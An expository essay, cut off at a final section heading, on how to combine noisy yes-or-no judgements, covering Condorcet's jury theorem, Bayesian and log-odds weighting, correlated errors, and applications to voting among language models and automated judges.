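# Combining noisy yes-or-no judgements, and why the result can be one that no source supports

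## Votes, probabilities and three ways a combined answer can lack support

Juries, medical boards and forecasting teams all have to combine several fallible judgements about one question into a single answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied the yes-or-no version in 1785 and worked out how often a majority of voters would be right. Statisticians later studied the version in which experts state probabilities. Philosophers and social choice theorists, who study how groups reach decisions, now work on both. In both versions, the combined answer can be one that none of the contributors gave, and it is often hard to tell whether that is a problem.

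Suppose someone flips a fair coin where a listener can't see it, and three observers each get a poor glimpse of it. Whichever side lands up, each observer names it correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three say heads. How sure should the listener be that the coin landed heads?

Every vote is for heads, so the share of votes is 100%. Each observer knows how poor her glimpse was and is 60% sure, so the average confidence is 0.60. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, gives a 0.77 probability of heads. In 1,000 such flips, the coin lands heads about 500 times, and all three observers are right in 0.6³ of those, or 108 flips. It lands tails the other 500 times, and all three are wrong in 0.4³ of those, or 32 flips. So the listener hears three reports of heads in 140 flips, and the coin landed heads in 108 of them, or 77%.

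Of these three numbers, only 0.77 is the answer to the listener's question. The share of votes isn't a probability. If a thousand such observers reported and 600 of them said heads, the share would drop to 60%, even though the evidence for heads would be overwhelming. The probability after hearing just one observer is 0.60, which is too low for someone who has heard all three.

### The terms, taken from the coin

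A source is any person, test or model that reports a judgement on the question. Here the sources are the observers. Each relies on a signal, which is evidence that points to the right answer either more often or less often than chance. Here the signal is the glimpse. A source's competence is the probability that its yes-or-no vote is correct, which is 0.6 for each observer. A credence is the probability that someone gives to a statement, and a prior is their credence before the evidence in question arrives. The coin is fair, so the listener's prior for heads is 0.5.

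Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, p/(1−p), in place of the probability p. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5. The listener starts from the prior odds and multiplies them, for each report, by how much likelier that report is if the coin shows heads than if it shows tails. For one observer that ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the whole calculation is

1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and 3.375/4.375 = 0.77.

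Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, turns the multiplication into addition. Each report of "heads" adds 0.405, each report of "tails" would subtract 0.405, and three reports of heads bring the listener from 0 to about 1.22. This is why Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, treats log-odds as units for the strength of evidence. A person's final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus a term for what that person has learned.

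The prior matters more than the fair-coin example suggests. If the coin lands heads only 10% of the time and the observers are as good as before, one report of heads moves the odds of heads from 1/9 to 1/6, a probability of 0.14. Three reports of heads raise the probability to 0.27, so tails is still more likely. Each observer's competence is still 0.6, but the credence after one report, which was also 0.6 for the fair coin, is now 0.14. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out that a witness's "reliability" can mean the chance of the report given the fact or the chance of the fact given the report, and that neither need match the witness's own degree of belief.

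The calculation also relied on conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is known, one source's report gives no information about another's. This is weaker than assuming that the reports are unrelated. If a listener who hasn't seen the coin hears one observer say heads, they should raise the probability that the next observer will say heads from 0.50 to 0.52, because the coin is now more likely to have landed heads.

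Independence is also hard to secure. Keeping the sources apart isn't enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), because jurors who vote in secret and never influence each other may still have heard the same misleading witness or sat in the same overheated room. An example from Neyman shows how shared evidence can change the right combined answer. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each has seen one earlier toss land heads, and each reports 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4 if they saw different ones.

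Multiplying the odds would give 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 4/5, which is too high even if the experts saw different tosses. The earlier tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but the experts are forecasting tomorrow's toss, and the earlier tosses are still correlated given only its result. Looking at different evidence is therefore not enough to justify plain multiplication, which requires the experts' reports to be independent given the outcome they are forecasting.

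A source or a rule is calibrated if the statements it makes with probability p come true in a fraction p of cases. Each observer of the fair coin is calibrated, because when she is 60% sure of heads, the coin shows heads 60% of the time. The average of their credences is not calibrated. When all three say heads, the average is 0.60 but the coin shows heads 77% of the time. When they split two to one for heads, the average is 0.53 but the coin shows heads 60% of the time. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier proofs that averages of forecasts tend to be underconfident. It also quotes Baron and colleagues (2014), who consider forecasters who all say 0.6 based on different information and write that someone who knew all of this "would have a right to much higher confidence".

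### Votes, probabilities, and rules that take either

The observers could have reported either a vote ("heads") or a probability ("0.6 for heads"). Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, calls the corresponding attitudes coarse-grained and fine-grained, and notes that people can agree at the coarse level while disagreeing at the fine one. For example, two detectives who are 55% and 95% sure that a suspect is guilty may both vote "guilty". Someone who receives only the votes can't see this difference, and has to make up for it with outside knowledge of how competent each detective is.

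An aggregation rule is a function from the sources' reports to one verdict or probability. The type of report doesn't determine the type of output. Majority voting turns votes into a verdict, while the Bayesian calculation for the coin turned votes into a probability. Linear pooling, or averaging, takes probabilities and returns their weighted arithmetic mean. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, illustrate it with three climate experts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whose equally weighted average is 0.5. A board that averages its members' probabilities and acts whenever the result exceeds one half is using a rule from probabilities to verdicts. The type of output affects what counts as support. In the coin example, every source supports the verdict "heads", but none supports the probability 0.77.

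People use such rules mostly because Bayes' rule, the standard they are meant to meet, needs inputs that people rarely have. The listener to the three observers knew exactly how each report depended on the coin. In general, a person would need a view, before hearing anyone, about every opinion that every source might report. For two yes-or-no propositions and two other people whose credences come in steps of 0.1, Easwaran and colleagues count more than 300,000 elementary possibilities. That is too many for a person to keep track of, so simple rules stand in for the full calculation. One of them, multiplicative pooling, multiplies the sources' probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results to sum to one. It happens to match Bayes' rule for the fair coin.

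People want more than accuracy from a combining rule. Dietrich and List separate epistemic grounds for choosing one (the result should reflect the evidence) from procedural grounds (the result should represent the members fairly). A committee that reports its average as a fair summary of its members' opinions makes no mistake, even if the average is a poor estimate of the truth. An unsupported result becomes a problem when someone treats it as the best estimate.

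### Three kinds of unsupported result

A combined probability can fall outside the range from the lowest to the highest probability that the sources reported. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. The combined probability of 0.77 is an example, because all three observers reported 0.60.

Synergy is easy to confuse with extremizing, which means moving an average away from the prior, often by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above one. An extremized average may fall inside or outside the range of the individual forecasts. The direction of the move depends on the prior. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, Lichtendahl and colleagues count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to 50%.

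A combined value can also lie between the sources' values and still be unlikely according to every source. This happens when the sources agree that the truth is near one of two extremes but disagree about which. Suppose two inspectors know that a workshop sells only trick coins, which land heads either 10% or 90% of the time. One inspector puts a coin's chance of heads at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Their estimates average to 0.5, which would make the coin fair, a possibility both inspectors have ruled out.

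The same thing can happen with whole distributions, depending on what is averaged. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares two methods on a pair of bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. One method averages the probabilities. The other averages the quantiles, which are the values that each source thinks the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, a 20% chance, and so on. Averaging the probabilities keeps both humps, while averaging the quantiles produces a single hump between them. With equal weights, that hump is centred on 2 and has about half its probability between 1.75 and 2.25, an interval to which the first source gives about 0.1% and the second 6%.

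When sources answer several linked questions, the combined result can contain a set of answers that no source accepts in full. It can also contain a relation between answers that every source denies, such as one answer making another more likely.

Majority voting on two coins can produce a set of verdicts that no observer accepts. One observer says that the first coin landed heads, that the second did, and therefore that both did. Another says that only the first landed heads, and a third says that only the second did. Two of the three observers therefore say that the first coin landed heads, two say that the second did, and two deny that both did. These majority verdicts cannot all be true, even though each observer's judgements are consistent.

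Easwaran and colleagues use two unflipped coins to show how averaging can change the relation between answers. One person gives each coin a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the flips independent. Averaging their opinions gives 5/18 to two heads, 5/18 to two tails, and 4/18 to each mixed result. In that average, the flips are no longer independent, because learning that the first coin landed heads raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9.

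### Why lack of support is not yet an error

A combined result that no source supports can still be right. The contradictory majority verdicts can't all be true, but the 0.77 is exactly right, and the 0.60 that every observer would endorse is wrong. For the trick coin, 0.5 is a very poor estimate of the coin's bias, yet a listener who trusts the two inspectors equally should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. The correlation between the two unflipped coins can also be justified, at least for a listener who thinks that one of the two people has the chances right but doesn't know which. A first toss of heads is then evidence that the person who expected heads is right, which makes heads on the second coin more likely.

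The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how strong the instinct is to expect a combined estimate to fall between the originals. Its author remarks that a combination of two estimates that doesn't land between them "probably isn't intended behavior", just after working through a case in which it should land outside them. Two experts start at 50%, and each drops to 25% after finding independent evidence against a claim. Together, their evidence justifies 10%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%, so the same two reports can justify a combined estimate below or above both of them.

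So a listener needs a way to tell good unsupported results from bad ones, and there are three competing views on how to do it. The first is that the answer should stay within the range of the sources, which for the three observers means 0.60. This fits the principle that Dietrich and List call unanimity preservation, which says that when everyone holds the same opinion, the group should hold it too. The second is that the listener should add up the evidence behind the reports, which gives 0.77. Easwaran and colleagues develop this view, as do Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) more recently in *Updating on the evidence of others*. The third is that close agreement should make the listener suspect a shared fault, and *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) supplies the mathematics. A one-in-ten chance that something made all three observers say heads, whatever the coin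 showed, lowers the answer from 0.77 to 0.65.

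## What majority voting does with independent signals

A majority vote among the three observers of the coin names the right side more often than any one of them does, and adding observers makes it more reliable still. This is Condorcet's result of 1785, now called his jury theorem. In its usual modern form it rests on four premises:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
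- Every voter has the same competence p, and p is above one half whichever answer is correct.
- The votes are conditionally independent, given the correct answer.
- Everyone votes for the answer they believe.

If all four conditions hold and the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right rises with every two voters added and approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, credit the mathematician Laplace with the first formal proof, in 1812. The theorem was then forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

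### Why the majority improves

Suppose n people vote. Any particular set of h voters is right, with everyone else wrong, with probability p^h × (1−p)^(n−h). There are C(n,h) ways to choose h voters out of n, so the probability that exactly h of them are right is

C(n,h) × p^h × (1−p)^(n−h).

The majority is right whenever the number of correct observers, h, is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of the binomial probabilities for every such h. For three observers with competence 0.6, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority's accuracy is 0.648.

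| Voters | Majority right, competence 0.6 | Majority right, competence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Two new voters can change the verdict only if the old majority led by a single vote and both new voters oppose it. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, going from one voter to three corrects a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and overturns a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The net gain of 0.048 raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.648. Each further pair of voters is also p/(1−p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, so accuracy keeps rising as long as p is above one half.

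The limit follows from the law of large numbers: as independent votes accumulate, the share of correct ones settles on p. A short proof uses the variance of that share, which is p(1−p)/n. For the majority to be wrong, the share has to fall at least p − ½ below its expected value. Chebyshev's inequality caps the probability of straying that far at the variance divided by the square of the distance, so

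P(majority wrong) ≤ p(1−p) / (n × (p−½)²).

With competence 0.6 the right-hand side is 24/n, so the error rate must shrink to zero as n grows. The cap is crude, since for 101 voters it allows an error rate of 24% when the true rate is 2%. A large group can be highly reliable even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters with competence 0.51 would produce a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987.

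With competence 0.4, the same law makes the share of correct votes settle on 0.4, so the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a group with competence 0.4 splits in exactly the same pattern as a group with competence 0.6. A listener who sees 61 votes against 40 therefore needs a reason beyond the count to think that the 61 are right.

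### What a particular result is worth

The 0.98 in the table is the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority of 101 voters will be right. Once the votes are counted, the probability that this particular verdict is right may be much higher or lower, depending on the count. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, distinguishes the two probabilities and derives the second from Bayes' rule.

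Suppose h voters say heads and k say tails, and the prior is even. If the coin landed heads, the probability of that count is C(n,h) × p^h × (1−p)^k. If it landed tails, the probability is C(n,h) × (1−p)^h × p^k. Dividing the first by the second cancels C(n,h) and leaves the odds of heads:

odds = (p/(1−p))^(h−k).

Only the margin h − k matters, because each vote for tails cancels one vote for heads. With competence 0.6, a vote of 2 to 1 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. A vote of 51 to 50 gives the same probability, so a listener learns only as much about the coin from those 101 observers as from a single one.

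This is compatible with the 0.98, because 101 voters of competence 0.6 produce a one-vote margin only about 2% of the time. Three voters produce one 72% of the time, and the majority is then right with probability 0.60. The other 28% of votes are unanimous and right with probability 0.77. The weighted average of the two cases is 0.648, as before.

Sasahara and colleagues work through a case in which 14 advisers with competence 0.7 produce a correct majority with probability 0.938, if a fair coin settles ties. After an 8 to 6 split, the probability that the majority is right is 0.845. But some disagreement is normal even in an excellent group. Among 20 independent advisers with competence 0.9, at least two dissent about 61% of the time, while the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

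Under the margin rule, a verdict with a smaller percentage of the votes can be better supported. In List's main example, 12 jurors out of 12 vote guilty in one trial, and 507 out of 1,000 do so in another. The second verdict is better supported because its margin is 14 votes, compared with 12 in the first. If competence is 0.6 and the prior is even, the odds of guilt are about 130 to 1 after the unanimous vote and about 290 to 1 after the close one.

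If the two answers aren't equally likely beforehand, the prior odds multiply these odds. List considers a defendant whose prior probability of guilt is 1 in 1,000, a court that requires 99% certainty, and jurors with competence 0.6. The court then needs at least 29 more votes for guilt than for innocence. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, but a jury of 600 would need only 315 votes for guilt (52.5%). A rule that demands a fixed share of the votes can therefore go badly wrong in a large jury. If conviction takes two thirds of the votes and each juror recognises a guilty defendant 60% of the time, a large enough jury will almost never convict anyone.

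All of this assumes that voters are equally good at recognising both answers. Suppose jurors vote guilty 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty, but also 40% of the time when the defendant is innocent. A guilty vote then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and an innocent vote divides them by 6. Starting from an even prior, a 2 to 1 vote for guilt leaves the probability of guilt at 0.46, so the majority is probably wrong. A 51 to 50 vote for guilt is overwhelming evidence of innocence, because about 91 of the 101 jurors would have voted guilty if the defendant were guilty. List proves that in such cases the size of the group matters as well as the margin. The margin is also not enough when some voters are more competent than others, because their votes should then be weighted differently.

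### Why secret voting does not make votes independent

Voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that polls its economic advisers in late 2007 on whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to confer. The advisers have still seen the same figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and they rely on the same theories about how markets move together. These common causes of their votes make their errors coincide.

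Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, uses a simple example to show that this breaks the independence premise. Suppose an onlooker knows the correct answer and has seen 99 of 100 votes, all of them wrong. If the votes were independent given the correct answer, the onlooker should still think the last voter as likely to be right as before. But a sensible onlooker would infer that something had misled the group and expect the last voter to be wrong too.

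Language models can make the same errors without conferring. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. Part of this gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, which could happen even if errors were independent, but the 87% agreement is hard to explain without common causes.

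A standard way to restore independence uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that events which don't affect each other are independent once their common causes are fixed. So one can fix the shared evidence, the shared theories and anything else that affects several voters, as well as the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the resulting conditional jury theorem. If votes are independent and competence is above one half given each possible set of these facts, the majority again becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

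The second condition is now far harder to meet. A juror may be right in most trials overall, but almost every juror will be wrong in trials like one Dietrich describes, in which an innocent defendant cries "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. If one fixes few facts, competence is plausible but independence is not, while fixing enough facts to make the votes independent will pick out some cases in which the voters are incompetent. Dietrich and Spiekermann call for a new theorem because of this tension. Dietrich adds that nobody can avoid the problem by checking whether the evidence in the case at hand is misleading, because that would require already knowing the truth, which the vote was supposed to find.

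Even when average competence is high, a single voter can be more accurate than a large group. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49, so each voter is right 74% of the time overall. As the group grows, its majority becomes nearly certain to be right on easy questions and wrong on difficult ones, and its overall accuracy falls towards 50%. The decline is slow because 0.49 is close to one half. A majority of 101 voters is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%.

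Repeated answers from a single language model show the same effect. Sasahara and colleagues note that when a model is asked the same question many times under fixed settings, its answers are independent given the question. This satisfies the independence premise about as well as anything can, so the outcome depends on competence. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models this way on 198 hard science problems. Taking the majority answer lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a great deal on a few problems.

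### How reliable a large group can become

Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement, the competence-sensitive jury theorem, keeps the premise that votes are independent once all the common causes are fixed. It lets competence vary from question to question, and requires only that high competence be at least as common as low competence, in a precise sense. For any amount, competence must exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. A competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49. (The example with easy and difficult questions breaks this rule, because 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never does.)

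Larger groups are still more reliable under these premises, but instead of approaching 1, their accuracy approaches the probability that competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. If the facts favour the right answer on 80% of questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%, the limit is 0.8.

Suppose each voter has a 0.7 chance of being right on the favourable 80% of questions and a 0.3 chance on the misleading 20%. A single voter is right 62% of the time. A majority vote among three voters is right 67% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 80%, and adding more voters doesn't improve on that.

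The same ceiling applies to confidence in a particular result. With each voter's competence taken as 0.62, the margin rule gives a 20-vote lead odds of nearly 18,000 to 1 of being right. The correct odds are about 4 to 1, because on a misleading question a lead that large almost certainly favours the wrong answer. In Gunn and colleagues' model of a shared fault, further agreement can even lower confidence.

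Correlation between votes doesn't produce this ceiling by itself. If competence were 0.9 on some questions and 0.55 on the rest, voters would tend to be right or wrong together, but the majority in a large enough group would still be right on both kinds of question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for interchangeable voters, the error that remains in a very large group equals the probability that shared factors push competence below one half. If shared factors never do that, correlation only slows the majority's approach to the truth. Pairwise correlation is therefore a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ widely in majority accuracy.

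Condorcet's original limit is most likely to apply when people can keep producing fresh evidence, as when doctors run one test after another on the same patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts even this case, since something in the patient's physiology might distort every test. On other questions, a group that has reached its limit needs better evidence more than it needs more voters. Discussion before the vote can supply some. Once the shared evidence is among the fixed facts, pooling more of it leaves the votes independent and usually makes the voters more competent, although discussion is often seen as a threat to independence. Discussion can also spread a misleading story to people who hadn't heard it. In the example above, if discussion turned half of the misleading questions into favourable ones, the limit, which extra voters cannot raise, would rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

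## How votes should be weighted when competence is known

If some observers saw the coin better than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. The rule that gives the group the best chance of being right weights each vote by the log-odds of that voter's competence. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived it for groups whose members share a goal but may differ in how well they judge what will achieve it, such as the three department heads of a firm. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reached the same answer independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already had the mathematics.

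### Where the weights come from

Suppose voter i has competence pᵢ, equally good for both answers, and the votes are conditionally independent. Voter i says heads with probability pᵢ if the coin landed heads and with probability 1−pᵢ if it landed tails. A vote for heads therefore multiplies the odds of heads by pᵢ/(1−pᵢ), and a vote for tails divides them by the same number. With wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)), taking logarithms gives

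log-odds of heads = prior log-odds + (sum of wᵢ over votes for heads) − (sum of wᵢ over votes for tails).

The verdict is heads if the total is positive and tails if it is negative. No other rule that uses the same votes can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, identify this rule with "naive Bayes", a standard classification method in machine learning. When all voters are equally competent and the prior is even, the rule reduces to simple majority.

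When votes are independent, a voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, a result Shapley and Grofman call "quite counterintuitive". A mediocre voter gets the same weight among experts as in any other group, because the other voters don't affect how much likelier this voter is to say "heads" if the coin landed heads than if it landed tails.

The rest of the group does affect whether a voter's vote can change the verdict. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three voters have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, which give weights of 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third voter outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow that voter, which gives an accuracy of 0.70. If the first voter's competence rises to 0.65, that voter's weight rises to 0.62 and the other two weights stay the same. Any two voters now outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is simple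 majority, which gives an accuracy of 0.72.

Without independence, there may be no good set of weights. Shapley and Grofman imagine an opponent who deceives exactly one of three voters, so that this voter is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which voter it is. If each of the others is right 90% of the time, a voter picked at random has a competence of 0.6, the same as the observers of the coin. But if all three say heads, the coin must have landed tails, because one of them is always wrong. The best rule is to follow the majority when the vote is split and reverse the vote when it is unanimous, and no set of weights can reproduce that rule.

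### One expert and four weaker voters

Suppose one voter has a competence of 0.9 and four others have 0.6, and the prior is even. The expert's weight is ln 9 = 2.197. The other four each have a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.405, for a total of 1.622, so they can't outvote the expert even when they all agree. The best verdict is always the expert's, and its accuracy is 0.90.

A simple majority of the five does much worse. If the expert is right, the majority is right when at least two of the other four are, which has probability 0.821. If the expert is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which has probability 0.475. The majority's accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

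The four weaker voters still affect how confident a listener should be, even though they can't change which answer is more likely. If they all agree with the expert, the probability that the expert is right rises to 0.98, and if they all disagree, it falls to 0.64. A listener who wants to be 80% sure before acting should therefore ask them.

Six voters with a competence of 0.6 could outvote the expert if they all agreed, because their combined weight would be 2.43. But they rarely all agree. It takes about 40 such voters for a simple majority to be as accurate as the expert alone, because most of their votes cancel out.

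Weaker voters can also raise accuracy when there is more than one expert. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either expert alone. The best rule follows the experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, and it is right 92.7% of the time.

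Many different sets of weights produce the same rule. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) cites a proof that there are only seven distinct weighted majority rules for five voters. Small errors in the competence figures therefore often leave the verdict unchanged, although they change how confident the listener should be in it.

Log-odds weighting has improved accuracy in tests on language models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), it raised the accuracy of nine small models' combined answers by 5.5 percentage points over equal weighting. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), 38 automated judges decided which of two responses was correct. Simple majority was right 70.4% of the time and log-odds weighting 73.9%, but applying nearly the same weighting to only the three most accurate judges gave 80.3%. If the judges' errors had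 been independent and their measured competences exact, dropping judges could not have helped, so at least one of those premises must have failed.

### Sources that are usually wrong

If a source's competence is below one half, the log-odds of that competence are negative, so its vote for heads is evidence for tails. Suppose three sources each have a competence of 0.3 and all vote heads. Each vote adds ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, for a total of −2.54, so the probability of heads is 0.07 and the best verdict is tails, which none of the sources gave.

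Tails has as much support here as if three sources with a competence of 0.7 had all said tails. Li proves that a source at 0.3 is as useful to a group as one at 0.7, and that only a source at exactly 0.5 is useless. Rozza and colleagues describe a source with a negative weight as "voted against rather than merely ignored". Such a source can even decide the result alone. If one source has a competence of 0.7 and another 0.2, the best rule is to choose the opposite of the second source's answer, which is right 80% of the time. Abramowitz and colleagues call such a source an "anti-dictator".

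Sources that are reliably wrong are probably uncommon. Being wrong 70% of the time takes as much information about the right answer as being right 70% of the time, since guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. An honest person who knew they were usually wrong would also start giving the opposite answer. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest two realistic cases: a remote sensor that has drifted far from its original calibration, and a political rival whose choices a voter always wants to oppose. They don't expect peer reviewers or jurors to be so reliably wrong.

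The most direct way to tell whether a source is worse than chance is to check its past answers against the truth, but this can take many answers. A source that gets 30 out of 100 questions right is almost certainly worse than chance. One that gets 45 right may not be, because a fair coin does at least that badly 18% of the time. In a panel of 53 judges, Li found two with accuracies of 41% and 45%. Even if those figures are exact, the judges' weights would be only −0.36 and −0.20, so reversing their votes would add little. Li advises removing judges that are reliably below chance, although the theorem favours reversing their votes.

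If the right answers aren't available, patterns of agreement can help show how accurate each source is, but on yes-or-no questions they leave an ambiguity. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) shows that the covariance between two independent sources' votes is proportional to (2pᵢ−1)(2pⱼ−1), where each p is the source's accuracy averaged over the two possible answers. Replacing every p with 1−p changes the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same. A listener can therefore rank the sources but can't tell which end of the ranking is more accurate without a further assumption, such as that most sources are better than chance.

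This ambiguity disappears with three or more options, because rejecting one answer no longer identifies another. Rozza and colleagues prove that agreement alone can then reveal each source's reliability, even if every source does worse than random guessing. Their proof assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The models that answered questions on Colombian law would violate that assumption, because they usually made the same wrong choice.

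### When the prior outweighs every vote

A strong prior can also make the best verdict one that nobody gave, even if every source is better than chance. With the coin that lands heads 10% of the time, tails was still more likely after three reports of heads. The prior log-odds of heads are −2.197, equivalent to one vote for tails from an expert with a competence of 0.9. Heads therefore needs a lead of at least six votes from observers with a competence of 0.6 to become more likely.

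In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) derive the best special majority from the same three quantities: the prior, the voters' competence and the size of the group. The share of votes needed falls as the group grows, as in List's court.

For this calculation, the observers have to report what they glimpsed and leave the listener to apply the prior. If an observer knew the coin's bias and voted for the more likely side, the listener would learn nothing from her vote. She would always say tails, because even a glimpse of heads raises the probability of heads only to 0.14.

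When one kind of error is worse than another, the best decision can also go against every vote. Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, calculates how far this difference should move the threshold. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 0.91. With an even prior, five jurors with a competence of 0.6 who all vote guilty raise the probability to only 0.88, so the court should acquit even though the defendant is probably guilty.

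People who disagree about the prior or the costs can still agree on the weights. Dietrich derives the weights from a condition called epistemic monotonicity, under which a rule that chooses an answer given one set of reports must also choose it given any other set that makes it at least as probable. With independent reports, this condition fixes the weights but not the threshold.

### Reports other than votes

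Dietrich also extends the result to any kind of report. The weight of a report is

ln(probability of the report if heads ÷ probability of the report if tails).

Abstentions and phrases such as "I am rather sure of guilt" can also be weighted, and each source can use a different kind of report. For example, if a juror abstains in 30% of trials with a guilty defendant and 20% of trials with an innocent one, an abstention has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.405 in favour of guilt, the same as a guilty vote from a juror with a competence of 0.6.

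If sources report calibrated probabilities instead of votes, a listener can weight the reports without knowing anyone's competence. When a source starts from the shared prior and reports probability x, the weight of its report is ln(x/(1−x)) minus the prior log-odds. With an even prior, the two detectives who are 55% and 95% sure of guilt get weights of 0.20 and 2.94. Track records couldn't replace these figures, because they give only each detective's average accuracy, not the strength of the evidence in this case.

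The listener subtracts the prior because each source's report already includes it. This is why the right combined estimate for the two experts who both reported 25% depended on their prior. The method still requires independent reports, which Dietrich considers a severe restriction.

### When only the ranking is known

Sometimes a listener knows which sources are better but not by how much. For example, polls close to an election are usually more accurate than earlier ones. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, study this case for independent sources that are all at least as good as chance. (A listener who knows which sources are worse than chance can reverse their votes, but may not know where to put them in the ranking.)

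Their main rule counts the votes for each answer in order, from the most accurate source to the least. An answer's strength is its largest lead at any point in the count, and the stronger answer wins. Suppose the top four of nine sources say heads and the other five say tails. Heads reaches a lead of four and tails never leads by more than one, so heads wins despite having fewer votes.

The rule protects against the worst case. Many sets of competences fit a given ranking, and some may make the rejected answer far more likely than the chosen one. Halpern and colleagues prove that in the worst set, every source down to some point in the list is almost infallible and every source below it is guessing. A large lead at that point would be overwhelming evidence, so the rule chooses the answer with the larger peak lead. If the listener has to fix the weights in advance, the best guarantee of this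 kind comes from a majority vote among roughly the top two thirds of the list, such as seven sources out of ten.

In simulations with ten sources whose competences were between 0.5 and 0.7, this rule was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the exact weights. Simple majority, with the ranking used only to break ties, was right 74.6% of the time. The ranking was almost as good as the exact figures because no source was far ahead of the others.

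The rule does much worse for the expert and the four weaker voters, even if the listener knows the expert is the best of the five. It is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for simple majority and 90% for the exact weights. If the expert says heads and the other four say tails, tails reaches a lead of three and wins, because the ranking doesn't show how much better the expert is.

Halpern and colleagues also tested the rule on state polls from the 2016 US presidential election, ranked by date. They treated each poll as a vote on whether a candidate would beat their polling average in the state. For Hillary Clinton, the rule scored 83%, compared with 75% for simple majority and 78% for the latest poll alone. On polls from October onwards only, simple majority scored 88% and the ranking rule 86%, so discarding the old polls worked better than ranking them.

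## The case for staying within the range of the sources

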